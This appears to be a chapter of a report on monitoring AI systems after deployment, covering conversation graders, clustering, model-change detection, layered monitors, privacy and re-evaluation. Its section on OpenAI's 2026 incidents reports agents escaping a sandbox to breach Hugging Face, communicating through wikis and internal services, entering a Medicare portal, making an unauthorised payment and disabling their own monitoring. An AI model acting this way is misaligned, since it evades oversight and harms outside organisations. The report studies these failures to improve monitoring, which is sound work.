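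Graders can also look for failures that nobody has defined in advance. Sheahan had OpenAI's reasoning models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, until the user told it to stop. Williams and colleagues' graders could hardly have found that pattern, because they labelled only the last message of each conversation and each message was harmless alone.

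More capable graders did this job better. OpenAI's GPT-5 found more real problems with fewer false alarms than o3, which did better than o1, and GPT-5's severity scores were closer to those of human experts. The test set contained far more problems than live traffic does, so we can't infer from it what share of alerts would be real in practice. A search that starts from the user's mood tends to miss failures that leave the user content.

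Clustering, by contrast, groups conversations before anyone decides what is wrong. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that does this, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the topic and the language. The system then turns the topics into lists of numbers (embeddings) and groups those that lie close together. Claude writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations themselves. The accompanying paper, also called *Clio* (2024), puts the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

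The best evidence for clustering is a spam network that Anthropic found with Clio in September 2024. Many automated accounts were using similar prompts to write text meant to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so even a perfect grader reading them one at a time would have passed them all. Clio also found harmful requests that the existing safety filters had missed because users had phrased them as translation tasks. Across clusters, Clio's ratings of how concerning the content was had a 0.71 correlation with the filters' ratings. The two systems broadly agreed, but the correlation doesn't show which was right when they differed.

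Clustering is poor at finding rare failures. The system deletes small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum size. With that minimum, a failure that occurs in fewer than one in 20,000 conversations would never get its own cluster in a sample of a million, even if the system grouped every case correctly. Clustering can also hide common failures if it groups conversations by topic, because right and wrong advice about the same medicine will end up in the same cluster.

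The categories can be wrong. In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Poorly worded questions produced misleading categories, and the mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. The groups had tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. A team that sees a worrying cluster grow should therefore check whether the conversations in it match its title before acting.

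### Detecting a changed model from outside

Companies that build on someone else's model cannot see its traffic or its weights, but they can send it the same queries repeatedly and test whether the answers have changed.

The log-probability tracking by Chauvin and colleagues, described earlier, is a two-sample test of this kind. It uses random shuffles to judge whether the probabilities of the model's possible first words have changed. Running it hourly costs about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test that uses algebra questions. It was also slightly better at telling changed models from unchanged ones, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.878. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

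In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed B3IT, a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature near zero, the model picks its most probable next token (a word or part of one). For most inputs, one token is clearly ahead, so a small change to the model leaves the answer the same. For a few, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can then break the tie. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal for a small change vanishes if one token leads and, in nearly all cases, grows without limit if two are tied.

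To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones to check for a change. If a prompt that used to get two answers now gets only one, the model may have changed. One prompt is weak evidence, since three answers from a model evenly split between two answers will agree by chance one time in four, but all five prompts would each get matching answers by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

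In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest rival that also used only text reached 0.88 for $67. In a field trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public record confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven are plausible but have not been directly confirmed. The researchers could not find border inputs for about a fifth of the services they examined.

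Other methods test a model's knowledge or writing style. *KBF* (2026) uses fixed questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. In a comparison of 16 models with one another, it missed 13 of the 240 possible substitutions, all of them upgrades. Missing an upgrade is less worrying than missing a downgrade, though an upgrade can also break software that depends on the old model's behavior. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to linguistic features of the generated text.

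Like other distance measures, these tests cannot show whether a changed model has become worse. The most sensitive ones also react to new chips or server software. The tests are best used as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller evaluation. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test queries and answer them with the old model. Because the queries go straight to the model, the tests also miss faults in the product around it, such as the Claude Code caching bug.

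### Whether harmful failures look unusual

Every method that looks for anomalies rather than errors depends on harmful failures tending to look unusual. Practitioners' reports show that this tendency is not reliable. Leest and colleagues conclude from those reports that many shifts are harmless and that some failures never appear as a shift.

Fluent false answers are the clearest example of failures that look normal. In one of Sheahan's cases, the assistant repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. It could not work in the background, and the user waited for hours. Each message read like an ordinary progress report, because language models learn to produce text that resembles what people usually write. The problem showed only when the assistant contradicted itself and the user became frustrated.

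Results on CIFAR-10.1 show the same thing. Its photographs look so much like those in CIFAR-10 that five methods for comparing distributions, given 50 images, raised an alarm in only 4% to 12% of trials, no better than the permitted false alarm rate of 10%. Yet classifiers do perform worse on these photographs, and D3M detected this in 74% of trials.

A failure that was already present when the team recorded its baseline also looks normal. ChatGPT's calculator hacking, described earlier, appeared with GPT-5.1. A monitor with a baseline from that model's first weeks would have counted it as normal, and a CUSUM would have stayed near zero as long as the rate didn't change. One way to catch such failures is to inspect the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that an open-ended audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Another is to compare performance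 with a fixed requirement instead of with the past. The digital health proposal includes such a test, with the null hypothesis that accuracy is at least the required level. A model that has been too inaccurate since launch fails that test, provided the hospital has labels.

Harmless novelty causes the opposite error, a false alarm. When a chatbot launches in a new country, its users may write in a new language, ask about unfamiliar laws and send greetings for a holiday absent from the baseline. A drift detector will raise an alarm even if every answer is correct. But novelty sometimes causes a real failure, as it did for the drinks manufacturer whose system did not recognise holiday labels. The alarm would look the same in both cases, so someone has to check the answers.

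Failures are probably more common among unusual conversations, but a detector that flags unusual conversations can still miss most failures. Suppose it flags the strangest 1% of conversations, and 5% of those contain a failure, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewing flagged conversations is then about five times as productive as reviewing random ones. But in a million conversations, the flagged ones contain 500 failures and the others contain 9,900, so a team that read only flagged conversations would miss 95% of the failures. The team should spend part of its reviewing time on conversations chosen at random, including ones that look normal.

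## Limits of money, staff, privacy and access

Someone has to check a monitor's alerts, so what a team finds depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how many alerts its reviewers can read. When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

### Ninety real alerts among ten thousand

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts are correct. If reviewers can read 500 of these alerts and pick them at random, they will find four or five harmful conversations on average. If the monitor scores its alerts, they can find more by reading the highest-scoring alerts first.

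Hiring more reviewers is expensive. At three minutes an alert, reading 500 alerts takes 25 hours, a day's work for about four people reading six hours each. Reading all 10,090 in a day would take 84 people, who would spend 99% of their time on harmless conversations.

A second monitor helps far more. Suppose it checks only the conversations the first one flagged, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It then passes on 81 of the 90 real alerts and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Reviewers can read all 181 and still have time for 319 other conversations.

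*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula. Let Ω be the odds that a conversation is harmful before any monitor has checked it, and let Λ be a monitor's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. With two monitors in sequence:

precision = ΩΛ₁Λ₂ / (1 + ΩΛ₁Λ₂)

In the example, Ω is about 1/100,000, Λ₁ is 900 and Λ₂ is 90. Their product is 0.81, which gives a precision of 45%. If only ten conversations a day were harmful, the same two monitors would have a precision of 7.5%.

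Adding the second monitor improves precision but reduces detection. It never receives the ten harmful conversations that the first monitor missed, and it wrongly dismisses nine more, so the pair catches 81% of harmful conversations instead of 90%.

### When two monitors make the same mistakes

The formula holds only if the monitors' errors are independent among harmful conversations and among harmless ones. For instance, the second monitor must be no more likely to flag harmless conversations that the first flagged than harmless conversations that the first passed. Real monitors often fail this condition. Any monitor that reacts to the topic may flag a novelist's question about how detectives identify a poison.

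Suppose the second monitor repeats the first one's mistake on 10% of the false alerts and judges the rest independently. It would then pass on about 1,090 false alerts instead of 100, and precision would fall from 45% to 7%. Reviewers who read 500 alerts would find about 35 harmful conversations, compared with four or five using the first monitor alone. *Agentic Security* warns that two monitors from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. If the second monitor always makes the same judgments as the first, it adds only cost and delay.

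A team can measure how much two monitors' false alerts overlap by having people label a few hundred of the first monitor's alerts. If the second monitor flags 1% of all harmless conversations but 11% of the first one's false alerts, their errors are not independent. Giving the monitors different evidence can reduce the overlap. One monitor might read the text while the other, called a probe, reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing that text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that probes picked up signals that text classifiers missed.

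### Ways to spend a fixed budget

A team that reviews 500 conversations a day gets very different results depending on how it chooses them. The row on users' moods is based on the assumption that this harm is about twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsened, as OpenAI found for the rule violations it studied.

| What reviewers read | Reviews a day | Harmful conversations found |
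|---|---|---|
| Random conversations (uniform sampling) | 500 | One every 200 days |
| Random conversations in which the user's mood worsened (risk-based sampling) | 500 | One every 100 days |
| The first monitor's alerts | 500 | 4 or 5 a day |
| Alerts that both monitors raise, if their errors are independent | 181 | 81 a day |

Uniform sampling is almost useless for finding a harm this rare, but it works well for common failures. If 2% of answers are wrong, reviewing 500 random answers will find about ten of them and give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Uniform sampling can also reveal failures that nobody built a monitor for.

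Risk-based sampling depends on the quality of its signal. If the odds of finding a relevant conversation are one in 100,000, a signal that doubles them still leaves them at only one in 50,000. Combining methods may produce better signals. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, which uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating.

Layered monitors find the most harm, but only the kinds they can recognise. In this example, the team should read all 181 alerts and use the other 319 reviews for random conversations and some that scored just below the first monitor's threshold.

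Layering also saves computing. If the first monitor costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p, the average cost is c₁ + p × c₂. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a study of factory inspection, gives the formula for p:

p = πR + (1 − π)F

Here π is the prevalence of harmful conversations, R is the first monitor's detection rate and F is its false alarm rate. Harmful conversations are so rare that p is almost equal to F, which is 0.1% in the example. If the second monitor costs 100 times as much as the first, running both in sequence costs 1.1 units per conversation, compared with 100 for running the second on every conversation.

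A first stage that raises too many false alarms loses most of this saving in computing. In the factory, only 8% of the images showed a defect, but the first stage sent 53% of them to the next stage, and 85% of those were false alarms. Detection therefore used only 5% less computing. The projected reduction with a false alarm rate of about 1% was 45%.

Sending more borderline cases to the costlier stage usually reduces misses and raises costs, but the benefit can be small. In tests in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening the band of uncertain cases hardly changed accuracy on four datasets. On a fifth, it sent most cases to the last stage and raised processing time from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

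### What production monitors cost

Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how quickly costs have fallen. An earlier version added 23% to the computing bill and refused 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse 38,000.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a more robust classifier that cost 50% more. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller model in front of it, which passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The smaller model still had to read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so they replaced it with a probe, which adds very little cost because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed.

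The final system cost less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier. When the team ran it on production traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. This rate shows how often the system would interrupt people, but not how much harm it catches. As evidence on harm, Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers never got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions in 1,700 hours of attempts.

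Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. In tests reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), combinations that sent fewer than 10% of cases to the language model did better than the language model alone. One cost about a fiftieth as much, though the error bars were wide.

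Probes are weaker on long inputs. If a probe averages its score over a 50,000-token document, a harmful 50-token passage counts for only 0.1% of the average. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring parts instead, which helped with long inputs but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) still described probes as less accurate than language models when used alone. It adds that checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

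OpenAI has devoted more computing to safety reasoning, up to 16% of the total in some launches, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content and a reasoning model examines it. Sometimes this check runs in the background so users don't have to wait, but a harmful answer may then reach someone before the check finishes.

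These figures suggest that large developers can now afford to screen all their chat traffic for a few well-defined dangers. They are of little use for estimating the cost of finding vaguer failures, such as poor medical advice, or of following an agent through hours of work. Participants in NIST's workshops singled out "lengthy agentic tasks" as a strain on resources.

### Too few people, too little time

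Computing is getting cheaper faster than skilled people's time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, considers human review valuable for ambiguous and high-stakes cases and for calibrating automated monitors, but slow and difficult to scale (*Frontier Mitigations*, 2025).

Reviewers miss more real cases as false alarms accumulate, a problem known as alert fatigue. With only the first monitor, they read about 110 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If boredom makes them overlook a third of the real cases, they find three a day instead of four or five. A manager can measure how many they miss by planting known harmful conversations in the queue, as the retailer's plan does with improper refunds. Fatigue affects users too. Rao and colleagues report that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback.

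Expert reviewers are scarce. A support worker can tell whether a refund broke the rules, but may not know whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. Workshop participants told NIST that they struggled to hire experts and train existing staff, and one warned of "blind spots and overconfidence" where expertise is missing. Bureaucracy can also cause delays. Another participant described waiting months for permission to run studies with people, even when the studies qualified for an exemption from full ethical review.

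Frequent releases give these staff more to do. Participants found it hard to check that they could monitor a supplier's new features before switching them on. The Frontier Model Forum points out that probes generally need retraining for every new model version. If a supplier updates its model every eight weeks and the team needs six weeks to adjust and test its monitors, the monitors are up to date only a quarter of the time.

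Competition discourages companies from slowing down. Monitoring costs money immediately, while its benefits are hard to see and partly go to other people. One participant said developers have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers want to pay for it. Others criticised a "move fast and break things" mindset in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. These opinions from people who work in the field identify obstacles but don't measure their size.

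### Traffic that nobody can monitor

A monitor cannot detect harm in conversations it never receives. If a developer can monitor 60% of its traffic and the monitor catches 90% of the harm in that share, the monitor catches 54% of all harm, assuming that harm is equally common in the unmonitored traffic. That assumption is doubtful because unmonitored traffic often differs from monitored traffic. For example, a bank's agents may handle documents and payments that ordinary chatbot users never ask about.

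One reason for such gaps is that a developer may have promised in a business contract not to keep a customer's data or let its own staff read them. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that these promises can prevent companies from sharing information about problems, and that the law may forbid them to share logs containing personal data without consent. Customers can have gaps too, because employees may use AI services through personal accounts unknown to their employer.

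Even when records exist, several companies may hold them. The developer trains the model, a host runs it on its servers, and a deployer builds it into a product.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights and safety test results | What the product is for and what happens to its users |
| Host | Server settings, errors and volume of requests | Whether the answers are right for the product |
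| Deployer | Users, complaints and outcomes | Changes to the model or servers |

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot starts giving wrong doses after the host changes a server setting. The pharmacy gets the complaints and the host knows about the change, but neither has the other's information. The developer may know from its tests that the model is sensitive to that setting, but nobody has told it of a problem. Participants asked NIST what companies should report to one another and when. A contract could at least require the host to announce changes and the deployer to report failures, with times and model versions.

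Downloaded open-weight models are the extreme case, because the developer usually receives no logs and users can retrain the model or remove its filters. Whoever runs the model can still monitor it, but someone who downloaded it to do harm has no reason to. A hidden watermark in the model's text is a weak substitute, since Rao and colleagues cite research showing that adversarial users can easily remove it.

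### Why privacy limits deserve respect

Privacy can be an obstacle to safety monitoring, but it also protects people. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes, and some use them as therapists. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. Someone who expects a stranger to read a conversation about suicide may decide not to have it, which would also be a harm.

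Most people whose conversations reviewers read have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, adding a second independent monitor cuts the number of harmless conversations reviewers read for each harmful one from about 110 to just over one. More precise monitoring therefore improves both privacy and safety.

Monitoring and privacy conflict more sharply over how long to keep records. The Frontier Model Forum considers logs a cheap way to find patterns that live monitors miss, but many users do not want companies to keep their conversations. If a company deletes all its logs after 30 days, it cannot use them to investigate a failure that someone reports after 60.

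Several techniques ease the conflict, though all of them sacrifice some information.

- **Summaries.** Analysts see only descriptions of large groups, as with Anthropic's Clio, so rare failures disappear.
- **Noise.** Differential privacy adds random noise to each count so that the result hardly depends on any one person's conversation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 14, it barely affects a count of 10,000 but hides a rise from two cases to ten.
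- **Redaction.** Software removes names and addresses. However, Rao and colleagues cite evidence that such tools miss much of the sensitive content in chats, and that timestamps and other details may still identify someone.
- **Local monitoring.** The customer runs the monitor on its own servers and sends the developer only the number of failures. The developer then has to trust the customer's count.
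- **Consent.** Users choose which conversations to submit. This protects everyone else, but it slowed Anthropic's 2025 investigation, and people cannot submit failures they haven't noticed.

A company can also keep some records longer than others. It might delete the text of conversations after a month but keep monitor scores and version numbers for a year. An investigator could then find out when a problem began, though not exactly what the system had said.

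### OpenAI's 2026 incidents as a test of coverage

OpenAI's disclosures of misbehaving agents can be used to test how well monitoring works when users' privacy is mostly not an obstacle. Many of the incidents happened during training and evaluation, on the company's own traffic. The models were often not yet on sale, but some of them still affected outside organisations.

The most serious incident OpenAI has reported happened in July, when models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with press reports on other cases.

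| What happened | When | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training used an internal software service as a message board | From 12 May | Late May | An OpenAI team noticed it |
| Agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 22 June | June; public in September | A wiki moderator noticed; outsiders later published the case |
| An agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 10 September | OpenAI told the government |
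| A model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI discovered it |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach; OpenAI investigated a security alert of its own |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had suitable monitors but was not running them on the evaluations involved. These monitors, which are models that read agents' written reasoning, were already checking many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because the company had already used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour.

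Wider coverage would not have solved everything. In late May, staff had seen agents using the message board and the internet without permission. When the internal service failed in early July, the leaders handling the failure either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. They fixed the service, and the evaluations resumed.

The German wiki case was also partly a failure to act on information. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the wiki on 21 June and that the agents' edits stopped the next day, which suggests that staff already knew. The company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, largely as a research question. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that outsiders made the case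 public before OpenAI did.

In the Australian case, such a delay kept the government from investigating or repairing a weakness it didn't know about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the dates of the access and the notification, which are 84 days apart. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI says these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that both sides reported no evidence of access to personal records.

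By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later, according to Forlini (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The four it added that week all dated from June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September. An OpenAI researcher told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that the causes were insufficient controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models' abilities.

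In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring by requiring monitors of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The rule covers all tool use by models in its stronger Astra class. By October, the company said it monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

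It also tightened its response to severe alerts, which now page staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule depends on few alerts being false. Twenty false alerts a day, each taking the full half hour, would take ten hours of expert time and tempt people to dismiss alerts quickly.

The company has also committed to publishing straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines are voluntary, unlike those in some new laws, and complex cases can take longer.

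OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which monitoring and a willingness to stop did work. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

The 19 incidents are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they are not a random sample. Better monitoring could raise the number even if agents were behaving better. Readers therefore cannot tell from the count what share of misbehaviour the company detects.

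The new coverage has weaknesses. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its monitoring in two cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI's monitors also rely heavily on models' written reasoning, and its evaluations found that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's, as Fortune (2026) reports, so a company can monitor more traffic and still learn less from each record.

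## Repeating safety evaluations after release

In safety re-evaluation, a team runs safety tests again on a system it has released, either on a schedule or after an event that casts doubt on the old results. Live traffic reveals only the failures that users and attackers happen to trigger. In a re-evaluation, the team chooses the inputs, so it can find out how the system handles a dangerous request before anyone sends one.

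| Activity | Question | Inputs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | Has this change broken anything? | A fixed set with known right answers | Before each change goes live |
| Safety re-evaluation | Is the released system still as safe as its developer judged? | Old tests, plus new ones for new threats | On a schedule or after a trigger |
| Continuous monitoring | What is the system doing now? | Whatever users send | All the time |

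Suppose an engineer rewrites the instructions of the retailer's refund agent. A regression test sends the agent 200 old refund requests and checks that it still decides them correctly. Now suppose the agent stays the same, but a security researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in a scanned receipt. This wouldn't prompt a regression test, and monitoring would show nothing until a customer tried the trick. A re-evaluation would test the agent on such receipts that week.

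### Why an unchanged model needs new tests

The result of a test for a dangerous ability depends on both the model and the tester's skill at elicitation, or drawing the ability out. That skill improves after release, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in use.

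Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry, can make the model much more capable without changing its weights. Suppose a model completes a step of a cyberattack in 20% of attempts. If someone builds a scaffold that makes ten independent attempts and recognises a success, the chance of completing the step rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

New uses can also make an old result irrelevant. OpenAI's reasons for assessing an existing model again include letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), publishing its weights and adding significant features, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. For example, a chatbot that occasionally writes a fraudulent email becomes more dangerous once it can also send it.

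Test results for a model's safeguards go out of date faster than results for its abilities, because people keep trying to defeat the safeguards. A filter that stopped every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) known in January may fail against one published in March, even though the January result was correct at the time.

Finally, testers learn to look for new failures. Nobody had a test for calculator hacking, the fake web searches described earlier, until GPT-5.1 started doing it. Once a team has a grader for a new failure, it can run that grader on older models still in service.

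### Calendar schedules and triggers

Retesting on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something has happened. If a team retests every 26 weeks and a new weakness appears at a random time, the next test comes 13 weeks later on average and 26 weeks later at worst. Retesting in response to trigger events is faster, but someone has to recognise the event. Suppose triggers lead to a test within a week for 80% of new weaknesses and miss the rest. A team that relied only on triggers would never test for one new weakness in five. If it also kept the 26-week schedule, it would test for all of them, with an average wait of at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.4 weeks.

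Useful triggers for repeating an evaluation include a published attack, a new group of users, a serious incident, and a change to the model, its prompt or its tools. But a change can't trigger a test if nobody knows about it. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, the company didn't know that the system serving its customers had changed, so only a scheduled test could have caught it.

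### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the firmest schedule. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic introduced these reports in February with version 3.0. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model, it must give evidence about abilities and behaviour, including evaluation results, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must also discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report.

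This reporting schedule differs slightly from a testing schedule. The information about models and safeguards can be at most 30 days old when the report comes out, but the policy sets no explicit limit on the age of the test results. Two events trigger an extra analysis between reports: the public release of a model significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, and a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than they do. A new attack on an old model does not trigger one, but Anthropic also promises to assess jailbreaks continually through red-teaming, threat intelligence and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

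Outsiders have limited means of checking the reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls them valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

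OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on triggers for re-evaluation, including changes in how the company deploys a model and unexpectedly large gains in ability from small updates. OpenAI also promises to reassess its evaluations as elicitation techniques change, and to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. This version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it announced that Astra had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might reach that level, and changed its assessment after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations.

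A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds a schedule. Published on 28 May 2026, it explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

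For models covered by the EU's law, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Further training, a riskier integration or a serious incident could all have that effect. For its most capable models, the company will also decide every six months whether an update is due. It will consider one unnecessary in any of three cases:

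- the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's own criteria

The first exception is hard to reconcile with the idea that a test result is only a lower bound. If better scaffolding has made an old model more dangerous, OpenAI may not find out unless it tests the model again, yet it can skip the update on the ground that nothing has changed. Lighter tests could show whether the risk has changed. OpenAI lists the release of an updated model and signs of a changed risk profile as possible occasions for them, but says only that it "may" run them. The second exception makes sense if the old model will soon be retired, but much less sense if customers will keep using it for another year.

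METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies that need a framework under the Code. The template has separate sections on independent external assessors, updates to model reports, and monitoring after a model reaches the market.

Google DeepMind has also accepted the general principle of repeating evaluations after release. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the company's policy with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that such policies typically provide for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, which is a looser commitment than a fixed schedule.

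These are mostly promises to consider regularly whether a model's risks have changed. A customer who wants to know when the model was last tested against current attack methods would have to look for the date in the reports.

### Making results comparable over time

A second evaluation is useful only if the team can tell a change in the model from a change in the measurement. The first thing to rule out is chance. Suppose a model always behaves well on 360 of the 400 prompts in a safety test and fails half the time on the other 40, so it fails about 20 prompts each time the test is run. The table shows how much two evaluations of this unchanged model typically differ (the standard deviation of the difference in failures per 400 answers).

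| Prompts in the second evaluation | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same 400 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| A new 400 from the same source | 6.2 | 4.5 |

If the number of failures rises from 20 to 25 between two evaluations, a team that ran each prompt once has almost no evidence of a change, while one that ran the same prompts ten times each in both evaluations has strong evidence. Repeated runs help much less when the second evaluation uses new prompts, because the new set may contain a higher proportion of difficult ones.

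Fixed test sets are better for detecting changes, but they become less informative over time. The prompts may leak into the training data of later models, or developers may train repeatedly on the kinds of failure the set contains. Suppose an old version fails 10% of a public test set and its successor fails 4%. The team then writes a fresh set in the same way, and both versions fail 11% of it. The successor has learned the published prompts but is no safer on similar ones, and without the fresh set the team would have mistaken the leak for a big improvement in safety.

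If evaluation prompts leak after a model has finished training, the leak cannot change the model's weights, but a model with a web search tool may find the published answers. A sensible compromise is to keep a private core of prompts and replace part of the set at each round. The team should also run the old version of the model on the new prompts to find out whether they are harder than the ones they replaced. This requires keeping the old version available after customers have moved to a newer one.

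Changing the grader can create the same illusion, because the measured failure rate includes false alarms. Suppose 10 in 100,000 answers are failures, and the grader catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 20 harmless answers. The measured rate is 29 per 100,000. If an improved grader catches the same nine but wrongly flags only five, the measured rate falls by about half, to 14, although the model hasn't changed. Rare failures are especially prone to this error because most of the answers the grader flags are harmless.

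If the team knows the share of failures the grader catches (s) and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags (f), it can recover the true rate p from the reported rate r:

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

The correction is sensitive to errors in f, though. If f is really 15 per 100,000 and the team believes it is 20, the estimate comes out at about 4 instead of 10. Grading the old answers again, as recommended earlier, is safer. Williams and colleagues had to do something similar in their study of OpenAI's models. They recomputed GPT-5's scores before comparing them with those of later models, because the graders had changed since OpenAI published its original safety results for GPT-5.

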